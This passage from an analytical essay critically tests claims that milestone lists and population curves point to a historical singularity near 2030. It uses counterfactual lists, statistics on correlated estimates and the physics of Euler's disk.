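| 4 | Ratios fall markedly towards the present | | 1.15 | very good, with a slight bend near t* |

The ratios on Panov's list run from 1.1 to 7.1, so the list is about as uneven as set 1. Only set 4 changed the exponent noticeably. If α falls from 5 to 2 as the present approaches, the factor α/(α − 1) in the formula for the rate rises from 1.25 to 2, so the rate climbs faster than a simple hyperbola.

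The sequences are less random than their name suggests, because the gaps between events shrink overall in all of them. They show that a hyperbola can fit gaps that shrink very unevenly, but not that it would fit gaps that don't shrink.

A short calculation gives a rough benchmark for Korotayev's R². If events fall at random on a logarithmic timescale, averaging one each time the years remaining before t* drop by a factor of e, the next gap is equally likely to take up any share of the time remaining, from none to all of it. Over the span of Panov's list, such events typically give an exponent near 1 and an R² of about 0.96. If, after each listed event, the compiler also skips any others until at least a third of the time remaining has passed, R² rises to about 0.997.

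The published fits, at 0.999, are more even than that, so something made the gaps on both lists shrink rather steadily. It could as easily be the compilers' habits as the history itself. Tsirel, for example, suspects that compilers prefer clearly unequal intervals.

### Industrialisation in Rome, China or Japan

Tsirel next asked whether world population would still have followed a hyperbola if the industrial revolution had come at another time. He chose three scenarios for their popularity in the literature rather than their likelihood. In the first, the ancient Mediterranean passes straight into the modern age. In the second, modernisation starts in China under the Southern Song dynasty. In the last, Europe never modernises, but Japan does in the third millennium.

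For each scenario he copied the real population figures above 800 million, the late eighteenth-century level, and moved them to the new date. He filled in the earlier years with a smooth curve, without checking how well it fitted a hyperbola. He gave Rome the slowest transition because an ancient industrial revolution would have needed ironwork of eighteenth-century quality, which takes a long time to achieve.

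He then fitted hyperbolas with an exponent of 1 to two sets of historical estimates, Kremer's and one that comes mainly from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben.

| | Actual history | Rome | Song China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with the real population of 1800 | 1800 | 600 | 1380 | 2150 |
| Kremer's data: years fitted | 2,150 | 1,170 | 2,400 | 2,600 |
| Kremer's data: R² | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
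| Biraben's data: years fitted | 4,500 | 3,750 | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Biraben's data: R² | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.967 |

The three counterfactual histories, Roman, Chinese and Japanese, all fit at least as well as the real one, and all fit better with Biraben's data. The singularity date shifts with the timing of the population explosion. If the date is 2027 in actual history, it is around 830 in the Roman version, 1610 in the Chinese one and 2380 in the Japanese one.

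The hyperbola fits some histories less well. Even the Japanese version strays from the curve at the end. When Tsirel delayed the explosion until the thirtieth century, R² fell to between 0.90 and 0.93, and he could improve it only by changing the population figures for the thirteenth to seventeenth centuries. A delay until the thirty-fifth century or later required changes as far back as antiquity. He thought this might indicate how much the pace of history can vary, but he rejected the idea that the first century had already fixed the earliest possible date of industrialisation.

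The test shows that two thousand years of population figures are compatible with singularity dates many centuries apart, which weakens any argument that the long run-up to the modern age pointed to our own time in particular. Because every version contains the same explosion, the test can't show whether a society could industrialise without one.

### Singularities in AD 64, AD 115 and 1834

Milestone lists are easier to alter than population figures, because the compiler chooses the events. Malkov kept Panov's milestones from the origin of life to the Axial Age and replaced the last five with events that would have mattered to a Christian in Nero's Rome.

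| No. | Panov's milestone | Date | Malkov's replacement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | about 500 | Alexander the Great | 330 BC |
| 16 | First industrial revolution | about 1500 | Roman expansion | mid-second century BC |
| 17 | Second industrial revolution | about 1835 | Birth of Jesus | year 0 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | Crucifixion | AD 33 |
| 19 | Collapse of the communist bloc | 1991 | Nero becomes emperor | AD 54 |

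Malkov put the singularity in AD 64, the year of the great fire of Rome. The fit was practically identical to that of Panov's own list with a singularity in 2018. The last-gap formula gives nearly the same date without using the date of the fire. The final gap is 21 years and ends in AD 54, so with Panov's α of 2.67 the singularity comes in 54 + 21/1.67, or about AD 67.

Malkov also makes an arithmetical error in his table, placing Alexander 490 years before the singularity instead of about 390. The entry is only a few places from the end of the list, but the 100-year error did not visibly worsen the fit.

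Panov could fairly object that the Roman events fail his criteria. Nero's accession did not resolve a crisis of the biosphere, and no new way of making a living replaced an old one. But a good hyperbolic fit does not show whether events meet these criteria. If the criteria are what make Panov's list better than Malkov's, his case depends on showing that each milestone meets them. Malkov also points out that Christians of the time saw Nero as the Antichrist and expected the end of the world, so their sense of living at a culmination was sincere.

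Dobrolyubov had tried something similar in the 2016 Russian version of his article on global society. He imagined an observer in England during the industrial revolution who knew nothing of computers. When the list ended with the new technologies of that period, Panov's formula gave a singularity in 1834 and an α of 2.5. Dobrolyubov suggested that the car, the aeroplane, radio and relativity could likewise produce a singularity in 1914. One might connect that date with the First World War, though he considered this too speculative.

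He also reports that Korotayev jokingly applied Panov's model to the ancient world in 2015, before publishing his own fits for 2027 and 2029. The result was a "Korotayev–Archimedes singularity" in AD 115, with an α of 3.25. Greek and Roman civilisation eventually lost much of its technology, but the western empire lasted more than three centuries after that date.

### Stopping the list early

Critics can object that the events on an invented list are silly. Shortening Panov's list avoids this objection because he chose every event on it. The table applies the last-gap formula to versions of his list that end earlier. One column of results uses his α of 2.67. The other uses the average α of each shortened list, so that later milestones do not affect the calculation.

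| Last milestone | Date | Last gap (years) | t* if α = 2.67 | α of shortened list | t* with that α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8500 BC | 29,500 | 9165 | 2.81 | 7843 |
| Cities, writing | 3500 BC | 5,000 | 506 BC | 2.99 | 981 BC |
| Iron, Axial Age | 750 BC | 2,750 | 897 | 2.87 | 718 |
| Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1,250 | 1249 | 2.82 | 1187 |
| First industrial revolution | 1500 | 1,000 | 2099 | 2.67 | 2099 |
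| Second industrial revolution | 1830 | 330 | 2028 | 2.69 | 2025 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | 120 | 2022 | 2.70 | 2021 |
| End of the communist bloc | 1991 | 41 | 2016 | 2.71 | 2015 |

The last rows are the best evidence in Panov's favour. The calculation from 1830 gives a date 198 years ahead, within 12 years of the date calculated from 1991. This would be an impressive prediction if someone had written down the list in 1830 and the later milestones had then occurred on schedule.

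The dates agree because the last four gaps shrink by nearly equal factors: 3.0, 2.8 and 2.9. Of the other 15 ratios on the list, only four lie between 2.5 and 3. History may have become more regular after the Middle Ages, but recent centuries also have far more recorded events to choose from, which makes even spacing easier to achieve.

Panov compiled the list around 2003, knowing which developments of 1500 and 1830 had turned out to matter, and ending it at 1830 doesn't remove that knowledge. Dobrolyubov's imaginary Englishman, who lacks it, gets a singularity date of 1834 instead of 2028. The agreement also depends on how the events are dated. If the second industrial revolution is dated from 1780, when Watt's steam engine was already in use, the list that ends there gives 1948 and the one that ends in 1950 gives 2052.

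The earlier rows also count against the formula, because the lists that end with cities, the Axial Age and the Middle Ages give singularity dates that passed long ago, and more of Panov's milestones followed each date. Someone who applied the formula in AD 500 would have expected the pattern to end by about 1249, but it continued for another seven centuries.

The Modis–Kurzweil series gives less stable dates. With the factor of 2.13 from Modis's exponential fit, the singularity date is 2053 if the list stops at the industrial revolution in 1775, 2011 if it stops in 1900, and 1994 if it stops in 1950. That last date is a year before the next milestone, the internet, and adding the internet moves it to 2035.

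Recent refits by physicists depend on the end of the list in the same way. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, obtained 2058 ± 18 for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. They required each curve to pass exactly through the last known rate and used the earlier milestones only to fit its slope. For Panov's list, this amounts to multiplying the final gap (rounded to 40 years) by 1.64 and adding the result to 1950. They concluded that the date "strongly depends on the chosen endpoint of the dataset".

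Their date for the Modis–Kurzweil series is also 20 years too late. Modis gave the ages of his milestones in years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them from 2020, which puts the internet in 2015. The corrected date is 2038, close to the 2042 calculated from the last gap using Korotayev's constant.

They also refitted world population and economic output with recent figures, again making the curves pass through the last data point. The new singularity dates were 2084 for population and 2048 for output. Earlier fits had given 2026 for population, using data up to 1958, and 2005 for output, using data up to 1973. Growth slowed after those years, but a hyperbola fitted to a slowing process still produces a singularity date, so the longer records only moved both dates decades later.

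### Lists without a singularity

Some lists do not produce a hyperbola. Malkov plotted the twelve geological periods from the Cambrian to the Quaternary in the same way as Panov's milestones and found none. From the Cambrian to the Jurassic, the periods last between about 25 and 60 million years, with no clear trend. The next period, the Cretaceous, is the longest at 79 million years, and the lengths fall steeply only after it.

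Tsirel found much the same with the finer divisions that geologists call stages. The last five, in the Quaternary, shrink roughly geometrically, whereas most earlier ones are of similar length. He had no firm grounds for preferring this scale to Panov's list as a measure of evolution, but it is based mainly on changes in fossils, and geologists did not design it to test a theory of acceleration. The method therefore finds a singularity only in lists where events become much sparser towards the past, and a major dispute is whether that pattern reflects the history of life or the compiler's choice of events.

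Dobrolyubov thinks much of the apparent acceleration comes from the compiler's choice of events. Panov's biological milestones begin with the rise of whole classes of animals to dominance, such as reptiles and mammals, then move to the apes and finally to single species of human. New species had been appearing at a similar pace all along, so moving from large groups to small ones makes evolution seem to speed up. He argues that the same procedure could make evolution seem to converge on almost any group of organisms. Tsirel adds that evolution was hardly faster in the age of mammals than in the Cambrian explosion, which produced new phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom, rather than new families and genera.

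A different criterion can remove the acceleration from human history altogether. In the 2019 English version of his article, Dobrolyubov listed the first appearance of each larger form of cohesive society:

- permanent settlements in 10,000 BC
- chiefdoms in 8000 BC
- complex chiefdoms in 5000 BC
- city-states in 3000 BC
- territorial states in 1500 BC
- a national society, Roman Italy, in 27 BC

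These dates lie close to a straight line, with one transition about every 1,893 years and a correlation of 0.991. The line gives a date of 2037 for a single European society and 3930 for a global one.

Dobrolyubov's straight line is no more trustworthy than the hyperbolas. It is fitted to six dates, and dates in chronological order usually correlate strongly with their positions in the list. Calling Roman Italy the first nation is also contentious. But his list covers most of the period in which Panov found seven milestones converging on the present, and the line fitted to it has no finite-time singularity.

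A curve without a singularity can also fit a list whose events do get closer together towards the present. In 2025, Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to milestones since the control of fire, with an R² of 0.985. That figure is not directly comparable with Korotayev's, because Modis measured the fit on a linear scale, where the latest milestones dominate. It is still high enough that a good fit alone cannot establish that a list is heading for a singularity.

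Tsirel still considers the acceleration real in both biology and society, though uneven, made up of several processes and somewhat exaggerated by the lists. He writes that it would be equally strange to deny either that society changed faster in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than in the Neolithic or that there were long periods of stagnation, such as the first two hundred thousand years of *Homo sapiens*. He thinks the fast periods often lasted about as long as the slow ones that followed, so a single date represents a fast period badly.

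The firmest evidence for acceleration comes from quantities that people can count without choosing milestones. Malkov also regards these as better grounded than lists of events. World population took more than a thousand years to double after the time of Christ, but only 37 years to double between 1950 and 1987.

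## Whether the agreeing dates are independent evidence

Even an invented list can fit a hyperbola well, so the case for a real law depends mainly on the agreement between the dates. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil series, while the population formula of 1960 gives 2026. Agreement is the strongest evidence when each estimate has different sources of error. Two people who have never met can still make the same mistake, for example if they learned history from similar textbooks.

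Two milestone lists can be independent in their authors, sources, criteria for choosing events, and the date from which the authors looked back. Korotayev's evidence concerns the authors and sources, but the criteria and the date of viewing have more influence on the singularity date.

### What Korotayev compared

When Korotayev asked Modis and Panov, both said they had not known that someone else was compiling a similar list. Modis had worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow. Panov first read Modis's 2002 article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

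Korotayev also compared the references used by Modis and Panov. He counted 11 for Modis, all in English, including a museum timeline, two university web pages and the list from Paul Boyer. Panov's 2005 article in Russian has 30: 18 works by Russian scientists, nine Western works in Russian translation and three in English. No item appears in both sets.

Modis's and Panov's milestones also differ. Only the origin of life has practically the same name and date on both lists. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between them "really weak". He argues that if such different lists lead to almost the same equation, the equation probably describes something real.

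This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but the lists are more alike than Korotayev suggests. Five of Panov's seven milestones in that period have a clear counterpart on Modis's list: the rise of the reptiles, the death of the dinosaurs, the early apes, the separation of the human line and the first stone tools. The paired dates differ by 12 to 27 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that Panov considered harmless.

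Korotayev's side-by-side table also stops just before the lists become nearly identical. The next table continues it to the present, using the Russian version of Panov's list.

| Panov | Date | Modis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthal culture, burials | 150,000–100,000 years ago | "Modern humans", first burials | 105,700 years ago |
| Modern humans lead, art spreads | 40,000 years ago | Rock art | 35,800 years ago |
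| | | Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 years ago |
| Farming | 12,000–9,000 years ago | Agriculture | 11,000 years ago |
| Cities, states, writing | 4000–3000 BC | Wheel, writing, large civilisations | about 2900 BC |
| Iron, empires, Axial Age | 800–500 BC | Democracy, Buddha | about 440 BC |
| Start of the Middle Ages | 400–630 | Fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 560 |
| Manufacture, printing | 1450–1550 | Renaissance, printing press | 1461 |
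| Steam, electricity | 1830–1840 | Steam engine, political revolutions | 1775 |
| | | Modern physics, car, aeroplane | 1900 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 |
| End of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | Internet, human genome | 1995 |

All ten of Panov's milestones have a counterpart in Modis's list, which adds only two. Korotayev mentions some of these matches but calls the names only "distantly similar". The recent milestones largely determine the singularity date, and both lists have one in 1950 and their last in the 1990s. The final gaps are 41 and 45 years, so the lists could hardly have given very different dates.

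Even if two people chose the same events because those events really were the most important, the second list largely repeats the first, and Korotayev can no longer argue that very different lists led to the same curve.

### Lines of borrowing

Kurzweil's "canonical milestones" are Modis's list without the Big Bang, so Kurzweil and Modis count as one source. Nazaretyan cited Kurzweil, Panov and Snooks as three independent calculations, but he had supplied the criteria for Panov's list himself.

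Panov took his periods of human history from Diakonoff and Kapitza. He considered them suitable because both men had studied a very long stretch of the past from a single point of view. However, both had already concluded that historical periods were getting shorter, so the human part of Panov's list isn't independent evidence that history accelerates. The agreement between his acceleration factor and Kapitza's is also partly a result of his using Kapitza's periodisation.

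Korotayev took most care to avoid overlap between Panov's references and Modis's, but this overlap is probably the least important. Panov added references to the English version of his article, including four articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Korotayev therefore worked from the Russian version, for what he called "the purity of experiment". But any two good textbooks give similar dates for the Cambrian explosion or the death of the dinosaurs because they rely on the same fossils and the same dating of rocks, so these dates are not independent measurements even when the reference lists are separate.

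Korotayev also made both fits. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, and Modis's exponential forecast ended in about 2025, so the original results were two decades apart. The dates came within two years of each other only when Korotayev applied one method to both lists. Using one method is the right way to compare lists, but any error in the method affects both dates.

### Looking back from the year 2000

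Modis and Panov drew up their lists within about two years of each other, at a time when people knew far more about the twentieth century than about the twelfth. Malkov thinks the gaps between events widen towards the past partly because recent events seem more significant and less information survives about earlier periods. In the 2012 chapter where he questioned his own list, Modis conceded that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern".

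In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber noted that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink to zero within the next few decades. He asked whether this was only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. He measured time back from the point where the gaps reach zero, in lifetimes of about 80 years, and his events fall at powers of two. Modern humans spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that point, writing appeared at 64 and printing in China at 16.

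*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) suggests that both individual memory and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. If so, important events would always seem to accelerate towards the observer's own time, which might explain why there have always been many prophets predicting the end.

Suppose the last chapter of a world history published in 2000 covers the previous 30 years, and each earlier chapter covers twice as many years as the one after it. The last six chapters then begin in 1970, 1910, 1790, 1550, 1070 and 110. If each opens with a milestone, the acceleration factor α is 2, the last gap between milestones is 60 years and the singularity falls in 2030. A book with the same plan published in 1900 gives 1930, and one published in 1500 gives 1530. Whatever happened in history, the date falls 30 years after publication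 because the last chapter covers 30 years.

Modis later argued that people are unlikely to have overlooked a recent milestone, because they recognised the importance of the internet and AI immediately, and that of nuclear energy in advance. This is a reasonable argument that the list isn't missing any great recent event, but it does not show that every recent event on the list belongs there, since people sometimes think an event is important when it happens and later find that it was minor.

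### Shared periods and a shared sense of scale

Both lists also follow a Western division of history. Tsirel points out that before early modern times, distant civilisations had so little contact that one could speed up while another stalled. The main turning points would therefore look very different from China, the Muslim world or, especially, the Americas before Columbus. Yet both Modis and Panov have a milestone near AD 500, when Rome fell, and another near 1500. Trubitsyn adds that the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half by centuries, so the AD 500 milestone is questionable even for the Mediterranean.

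One of Modis's sources, Carl Sagan's calendar, is broader. As Modis reproduces it, the calendar has an entry for about AD 1000 that includes Song China, the Maya and the Mongols. But Modis's own list has no milestone between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance. Panov's Russian sources do not remove this bias, because Russian historians also divide history into ancient, medieval and modern periods.

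Tsirel's psychological explanation of α would also affect both lists. He thinks people see the past much as they see a road receding into the distance, where steps that look equal are longer the further away they are. In his account, people confidently see two periods as different in scale only at a ratio of 2.5 to 3. At 2 to 2.5 they are unsure, and at 1.5 to 2 a difference in scale is very doubtful.

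He supports this with examples from geology, where series with ratios of 2.5 to 4 are common. One researcher arranged geological time in nested levels, from hours to hundreds of millions of years, each three to four times as long as the one below. Another group argued that natural objects, from grains of soil to planets, come in preferred sizes that differ by an average factor of 3.5.

The geological examples are weaker support than they look, because if rocks and planets really do come in preferred sizes, the ratio comes from nature instead of the observer. Tsirel also cites no experiment in which people judged intervals of time. His explanation fits Panov's average of 2.67 better than Modis's 2.13, which is below the supposed threshold. Modis also took his spacing from clusters of other people's dates instead of choosing it by eye. The explanation can still matter without being exact, because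 any habit that keeps α between about 2 and 3 puts the singularity date within one gap of the last milestone.

### Why 2030 needs no law

The last-gap formula shows how these habits combine when a compiler writing around 2000 includes one milestone from the middle of the twentieth century and one from its last decade. The table sets the earlier milestone at 1950 and varies the last milestone and α.

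| Last milestone | α = 3 | α = 2.67 | α = 2.13 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2010 | 2014 | 2025 | 2030 |
| 1995 | 2018 | 2022 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2000 | 2025 | 2030 | 2044 | 2050 |

The twelve dates range from 2010 to 2050 and average about 2029. To produce any of them, a compiler only has to count the arrival of computers and nuclear weapons, and something from the 1990s, as great turning points, and space the earlier events in the usual way. Evolution need not follow a law. In 2000, most educated people would probably have agreed about computers and nuclear weapons, and many would have agreed about something from the 1990s.

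A list with different final entries gives a different date. Richard Coren's list of "critical transitions", which Korotayev's comparison omits, ends with printing in about 1445 and digital computers in about 1945. Its gaps shrink by an average factor of about 4.7, so the formula gives 1945 + 500/3.7, or about 2080. Coren compiled his list separately and covered the same history, but he included nothing from the 1990s.

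### How much agreement is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to discount estimates that share their errors. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With four estimates and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Even an unlimited number of estimates would be worth only 1/0.8, or 1.25.

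A correlation of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variance, the average squared error, comes from causes that all the estimates share. Suppose shared habits typically shift every date 18 years from the true one, and each compiler's own choices add an error of 9 years. A single date is then typically wrong by about 20 years. Averaging four dates would halve this to 10 years if the errors were independent, but here the average is still typically wrong by 18.6 years. Dates from two such lists would typically differ by only about 13 years, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Comparing the lists cannot reveal the shared error because that error moves all the dates together.

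Nobody has measured the correlation for milestone lists, so 0.8 is only an illustration. A high value seems reasonable for two lists that both end with milestones in 1950 and the 1990s. The correlation would be lower for lists that end in different centuries or come from different historical traditions.

Another way to weigh the agreement is to use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the hypothesis's odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives its new odds.

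Suppose someone gives a real law a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that a second list gives a date within 20 years of the first. Given the wide margins of the fits, a real law might produce this agreement 60 per cent of the time. How much the evidence counts then depends on what would happen without a law:

| Without a law | Chance of agreement | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a law |
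|---|---|---|---|
| The second date could fall anywhere in a period of 1,000 years | 4% | 15 | 63% |
| Shared habits pull both dates towards the near future | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |

The agreement seems impressive because people compare it with chance, as in the first row. The second row gives the more realistic comparison for lists made around 2000. The figures of 60 and 50 per cent are guesses, but the ratio stays small as long as shared habits produce agreement nearly as often as a law would.

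The even closer agreement between 2027 and 2029 adds little evidence. A simple calculation earlier gave each date a range of about 2000 to 2075. With margins that wide and independent errors, two fits estimating the same true date would come within two years of each other only about 6 per cent of the time. If the fits share four-fifths of their error variance, the figure is about 12 per cent. The likely reasons for such close agreement are therefore luck and shared errors.

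### Population as separate evidence

Malkov accepts most of these objections to the milestone lists, but still asks why authors with such subjective approaches get similar results and why their exponents are so close to 1. Any list with steadily shrinking gaps produces an exponent close to 1, and the habits described above can account for the similar dates. That leaves the steady shrinking over billions of years to explain. The habits probably exaggerate it, but some of it must be real, since industry followed farming much sooner than farming followed the first stone tools.

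World population is the best candidate for independent evidence. Von Foerster and his colleagues had no connection with Modis or Panov, used different data and did not have to choose any events. They also made their calculation in 1960, four decades before the milestone lists. Anyone who attributes the dates entirely to the selection of milestones has to explain why a curve fitted to population figures gives almost the same year.

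Population data do not firmly support a date of 2026. Tsirel fitted a hyperbola to population estimates from about 5000 BC to the 1960s and got a date between 2040 and 2070, with an exponent of 0.87 to 0.93. His fit was less accurate than the published ones, and to get it he had to either assume that the early jump in population came with farming rather than with bronze or iron, or leave out the data from before classical antiquity. Johansen and Sornette's fit to population data gave 2052, and Bellina and colleagues' gave 2084.

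A singularity date fitted to population figures also depends on when the observer looks back. Malkov took population estimates for 3000 to 200 BC, when iron tools were spreading and growth was fast. A hyperbola fitted them very well, with an exponent of 1.00 and a singularity in AD 1. By that year growth was slowing, and by AD 600 the burst was over. The ancient figures are modern reconstructions, so the exact exponent means little. But the example shows that a hyperbola fitted to data from a burst of growth can put the singularity fairly soon after the data end, even when nobody has selected any events.

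Population data are therefore good evidence that growth accelerated over the last few centuries, but much weaker evidence for 2027 or 2029 in particular. Von Foerster's date was independent of the milestone lists except that it shared their modern viewpoint. If more people produce more inventions, as Kremer argued, population and milestones may well have accelerated together. That would make a shared cause plausible, but it would not determine a common date to within a few years.

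### A fair test

A better test would start with written criteria, published before anyone compiles a list. Panov's four signs of a milestone could serve as the criteria if they also included a minimum size for the crisis. The organisers would have to decide in advance how to date events that take centuries, which curve to fit, and whether to fix the exponent at 1. On Panov's list, such choices moved the singularity date by decades.

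The compilers should include historians from different traditions, such as Chinese, Indian, Islamic, Latin American and European, and geologists and biologists for the earlier periods. They should not know that anyone will calculate a date from their lists, and could be told the lists are for a neutral purpose, such as a museum timeline. They should work without seeing anyone else's list, unlike the scientists who suggested additions to Modis's 2025 list after seeing his selection.

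The organisers would need dozens of lists, and the person who fits the curves should not know who compiled each one. If lists from the same tradition give similar dates while different traditions disagree, the organisers could estimate how much of the error is shared instead of guessing a correlation. Independent judges could also check whether each event meets the criteria, without knowing its effect on t*.

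The viewpoint in time is harder to vary, because everyone alive today knows about computers. Researchers could vary it by using the same rules to extract milestones from world histories and encyclopaedias published around 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950. The older authors did not know the true age of the Earth, but this would matter little because the earliest milestones barely affect the date. If there is a real law, the books should all give dates near 2030, within their margins of error, but if Schmidhuber's rule is right, each should give a date some decades after its own publication.

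Authors in 1850 could not yet know which recent events would matter, and supporters of the law might raise this as an objection. It applies equally to authors in 2000, who had no more hindsight about the events of 1950 to 2000. The dates near 2030 depend on their judgement of those events more than on anything else in the lists.

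## What a finite-time singularity could mean physically

Many formulas in physics go to infinity at a definite time. The real quantity never does, because some effect that the formula leaves out becomes dominant first. The same must be true of a milestone curve, but the curve does not show which effect will become dominant, or when. Authors who agree on a singularity date near 2030 therefore disagree about what the date means.

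### A disk that outlasts its singularity

A coin spun on a table rattles faster and faster as it settles, then stops abruptly. Euler's disk, a toy based on this motion, is a heavy steel disk on a slightly hollow mirror, and it can keep going for up to 150 seconds. While it rolls on its rim, the point of contact circles at a rate Ω that depends on the tilt θ:

Ω² sin θ = 4g/R

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the disk's radius. For a disk 75 millimetres across, the contact point goes round about 39 times a second at a tilt of 1 degree and 123 times a second at a tenth of a degree. As the disk loses energy, its tilt decreases, and the formula gives an infinite rate when the tilt reaches zero. The disk's energy is also zero at that moment, so the infinite rate does not require infinite energy.

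Thorne, Zareei and colleagues (2026), in *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk*, filmed the last ten seconds of this motion at 1,000 frames a second. They calculated the singular time from the final tenth of a second, when the tilt closely followed a power of the time remaining. The disks kept moving for about 3 milliseconds after the singular time. The researchers think the disks had lost contact with the surface by then.

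The formula assumes that the disk stays in contact with the table. At a tilt of a hundredth of a degree, the disk's raised edge is only about a hundredth of a millimetre above the table. Baranyai and Várkonyi (2017) point out in *Imperfections, impacts, and the singularity of Euler's disk* that the slightest flaw or a speck of dust is then enough to make the disk lift off and strike the surface. Such imperfections hardly matter while the disk is steeply tilted, but they determine how the motion ends.

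Baranyai and Várkonyi also modelled a disk with many corners that hit the table in turn. In the regular form of this motion, each gap between impacts is shorter than the last by a constant factor, as in Panov's rule. Infinitely many impacts fit into a finite time, but only because the model treats each one as instantaneous. Real impacts take time, so they overlap once the gaps between them become shorter than the impacts themselves.

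The historical events in these sequences also take time. Dobrolyubov observes that the appearance of *Homo sapiens* is an event in Big History but a long process on the scale of human evolution. By Panov's dates, the transition to farming took about 3,000 years, and the gap to the next milestone was about 5,000 years. If the gaps kept shrinking and the transitions did not speed up equally, the milestones would eventually overlap and nobody could count them.

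The disk also shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a curve. Thorne and colleagues found that rolling friction controls the early motion and air drag controls the end, so a law fitted to the early motion would be wrong near the singularity. Competing theories of the final phase give exponents as close as 4/9 and 1/2, which are hard to tell apart in the data. The researchers identified the cause by changing the disk's mass, removing nine-tenths of the air and replacing the disk with a ring. Similar experiments can't be done on history, such as removing coal or halving the population.

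### Milestones less than a day apart

Panov's last gap, from 1950 to 1991, is 41 years. With his acceleration factor of 2.67, the later gaps would be:

| Steps after the 41-year gap | Length of gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years |
| 2 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 10 months |
| 10 | 20 hours |
| 22 | half a second |
| 25 | 0.03 seconds |

Each of these gaps would have to separate two changes as great as the invention of farming. After 25 steps, the gap is shorter than the time light takes to cross the Earth's diameter, so no milestone could affect the whole planet before the next one occurred.

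The pattern would surely fail long before that. People need years to build factories and decades to train a new generation, and 41 years is already not much longer than a generation. If the shortest possible gap is one year, only three more gaps are possible after 1991, and if it is 20 years, the pattern had already ended by then. The end date therefore depends on the minimum gap, which is not in the list.

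The number of milestones also goes to infinity at t*, but only logarithmically, which is extremely slow. Panov's Russian list has 20 milestones up to 1991, and it would have only 40 one second before the singularity. One Planck time before the singularity (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in present-day physics), it would have about 142.

Korotayev treats the number of milestones as the level of complexity on Earth, with each milestone adding one unit. On that scale, complexity would barely double by the last second before t*, even though its growth rate would be enormous. On Modis's measure, the total rises steeply near t*. Whether complexity "explodes" therefore depends on how the author measures it. Johansen and Sornette give an equation in which the growth rate goes to infinity at t* while the quantity stays finite.

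### Continued explosive change

Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, describe a continuing debate over whether change will accelerate further, slow down, flatten or collapse.

Those who expect further acceleration, above all Kurzweil, rely on feedback. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress makes further progress easier. David LePoire, of Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, writes this in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* as

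dy/dt = ky²

where y is the level of development and k is a constant. This is the same square law as for population. In his account, Kurzweil expects new technologies to replace chips when chips reach their limits, as chips replaced vacuum tubes, and to improve even faster.

The feedback is real, and AI could strengthen it by doing the work of researchers. But its speed is limited by the slowest step that cannot be skipped. An AI might design a drug in an hour, but a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years. With such steps, growth could be very fast for a long time, but the gaps between events could not shrink to zero.

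Taken literally, Korotayev's curve for the Modis–Kurzweil series gives about one milestone a year at the end of 2026 and two a year at the start of 2028. If world output followed the squared hyperbola that fitted it until 1973, but with t* in 2029, it would have been growing at about 80 per cent a year in mid-2026. Kurzweil rejected a literal infinity, and a more reasonable version of his view, which doesn't need a singularity date, is that output, productivity and research will all speed up noticeably around 2030.

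### An inflection, then a slowdown

Modis, LePoire and Korotayev expect the curve to bend instead. LePoire adds a limit to the feedback:

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

Now y is the share of all possible discoveries that people have made, from 0 to 1. While y is small, 1 − y is close to 1 and the curve is almost a hyperbola. Growth is 81 per cent of what the feedback alone would give at y = 0.1, and 25 per cent at y = 0.5. The percentage growth rate peaks when a third of the discoveries have been made, and the absolute rate peaks at half. In real data, the two rates may therefore peak at different times, as they did for population.

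Growth of this kind falls further behind a hyperbola over time, which would explain why the singularity dates estimated from population and world output moved later as new data arrived.

LePoire attributes the limit to more expensive energy, scarcer natural resources, slower discovery in the physical sciences and the cost of maintaining the environment. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, he adds the costs of rapid change itself. Skills become obsolete, companies delay investment or make it short-term, and people adopt technologies before anyone has tested them on a large scale. He also asks how close people would have come to the singularity on a planet without oil. They would probably have slowed down earlier, so the timing of the slowdown depends on resources as well as on the earlier curve.

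Change is fastest at the inflection point, so a slowdown of this kind would not feel like stagnation. LePoire suggests that if the inflection point came in 2000, the twenty-first century might mirror the twentieth, with change at first continuing at much the same pace. The forecast is thus that change in 2030 will be rapid but no longer accelerating. Modis does not expect another milestone until about 2050.

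Korotayev puts the turn in 1973, but this date comes from data on population and world output, not milestones. Neither of the lists he analysed has a milestone between 1950 and the 1990s, so they cannot show a turn in 1973. If AI counts as a milestone, the gaps on Modis's list have since shortened again.

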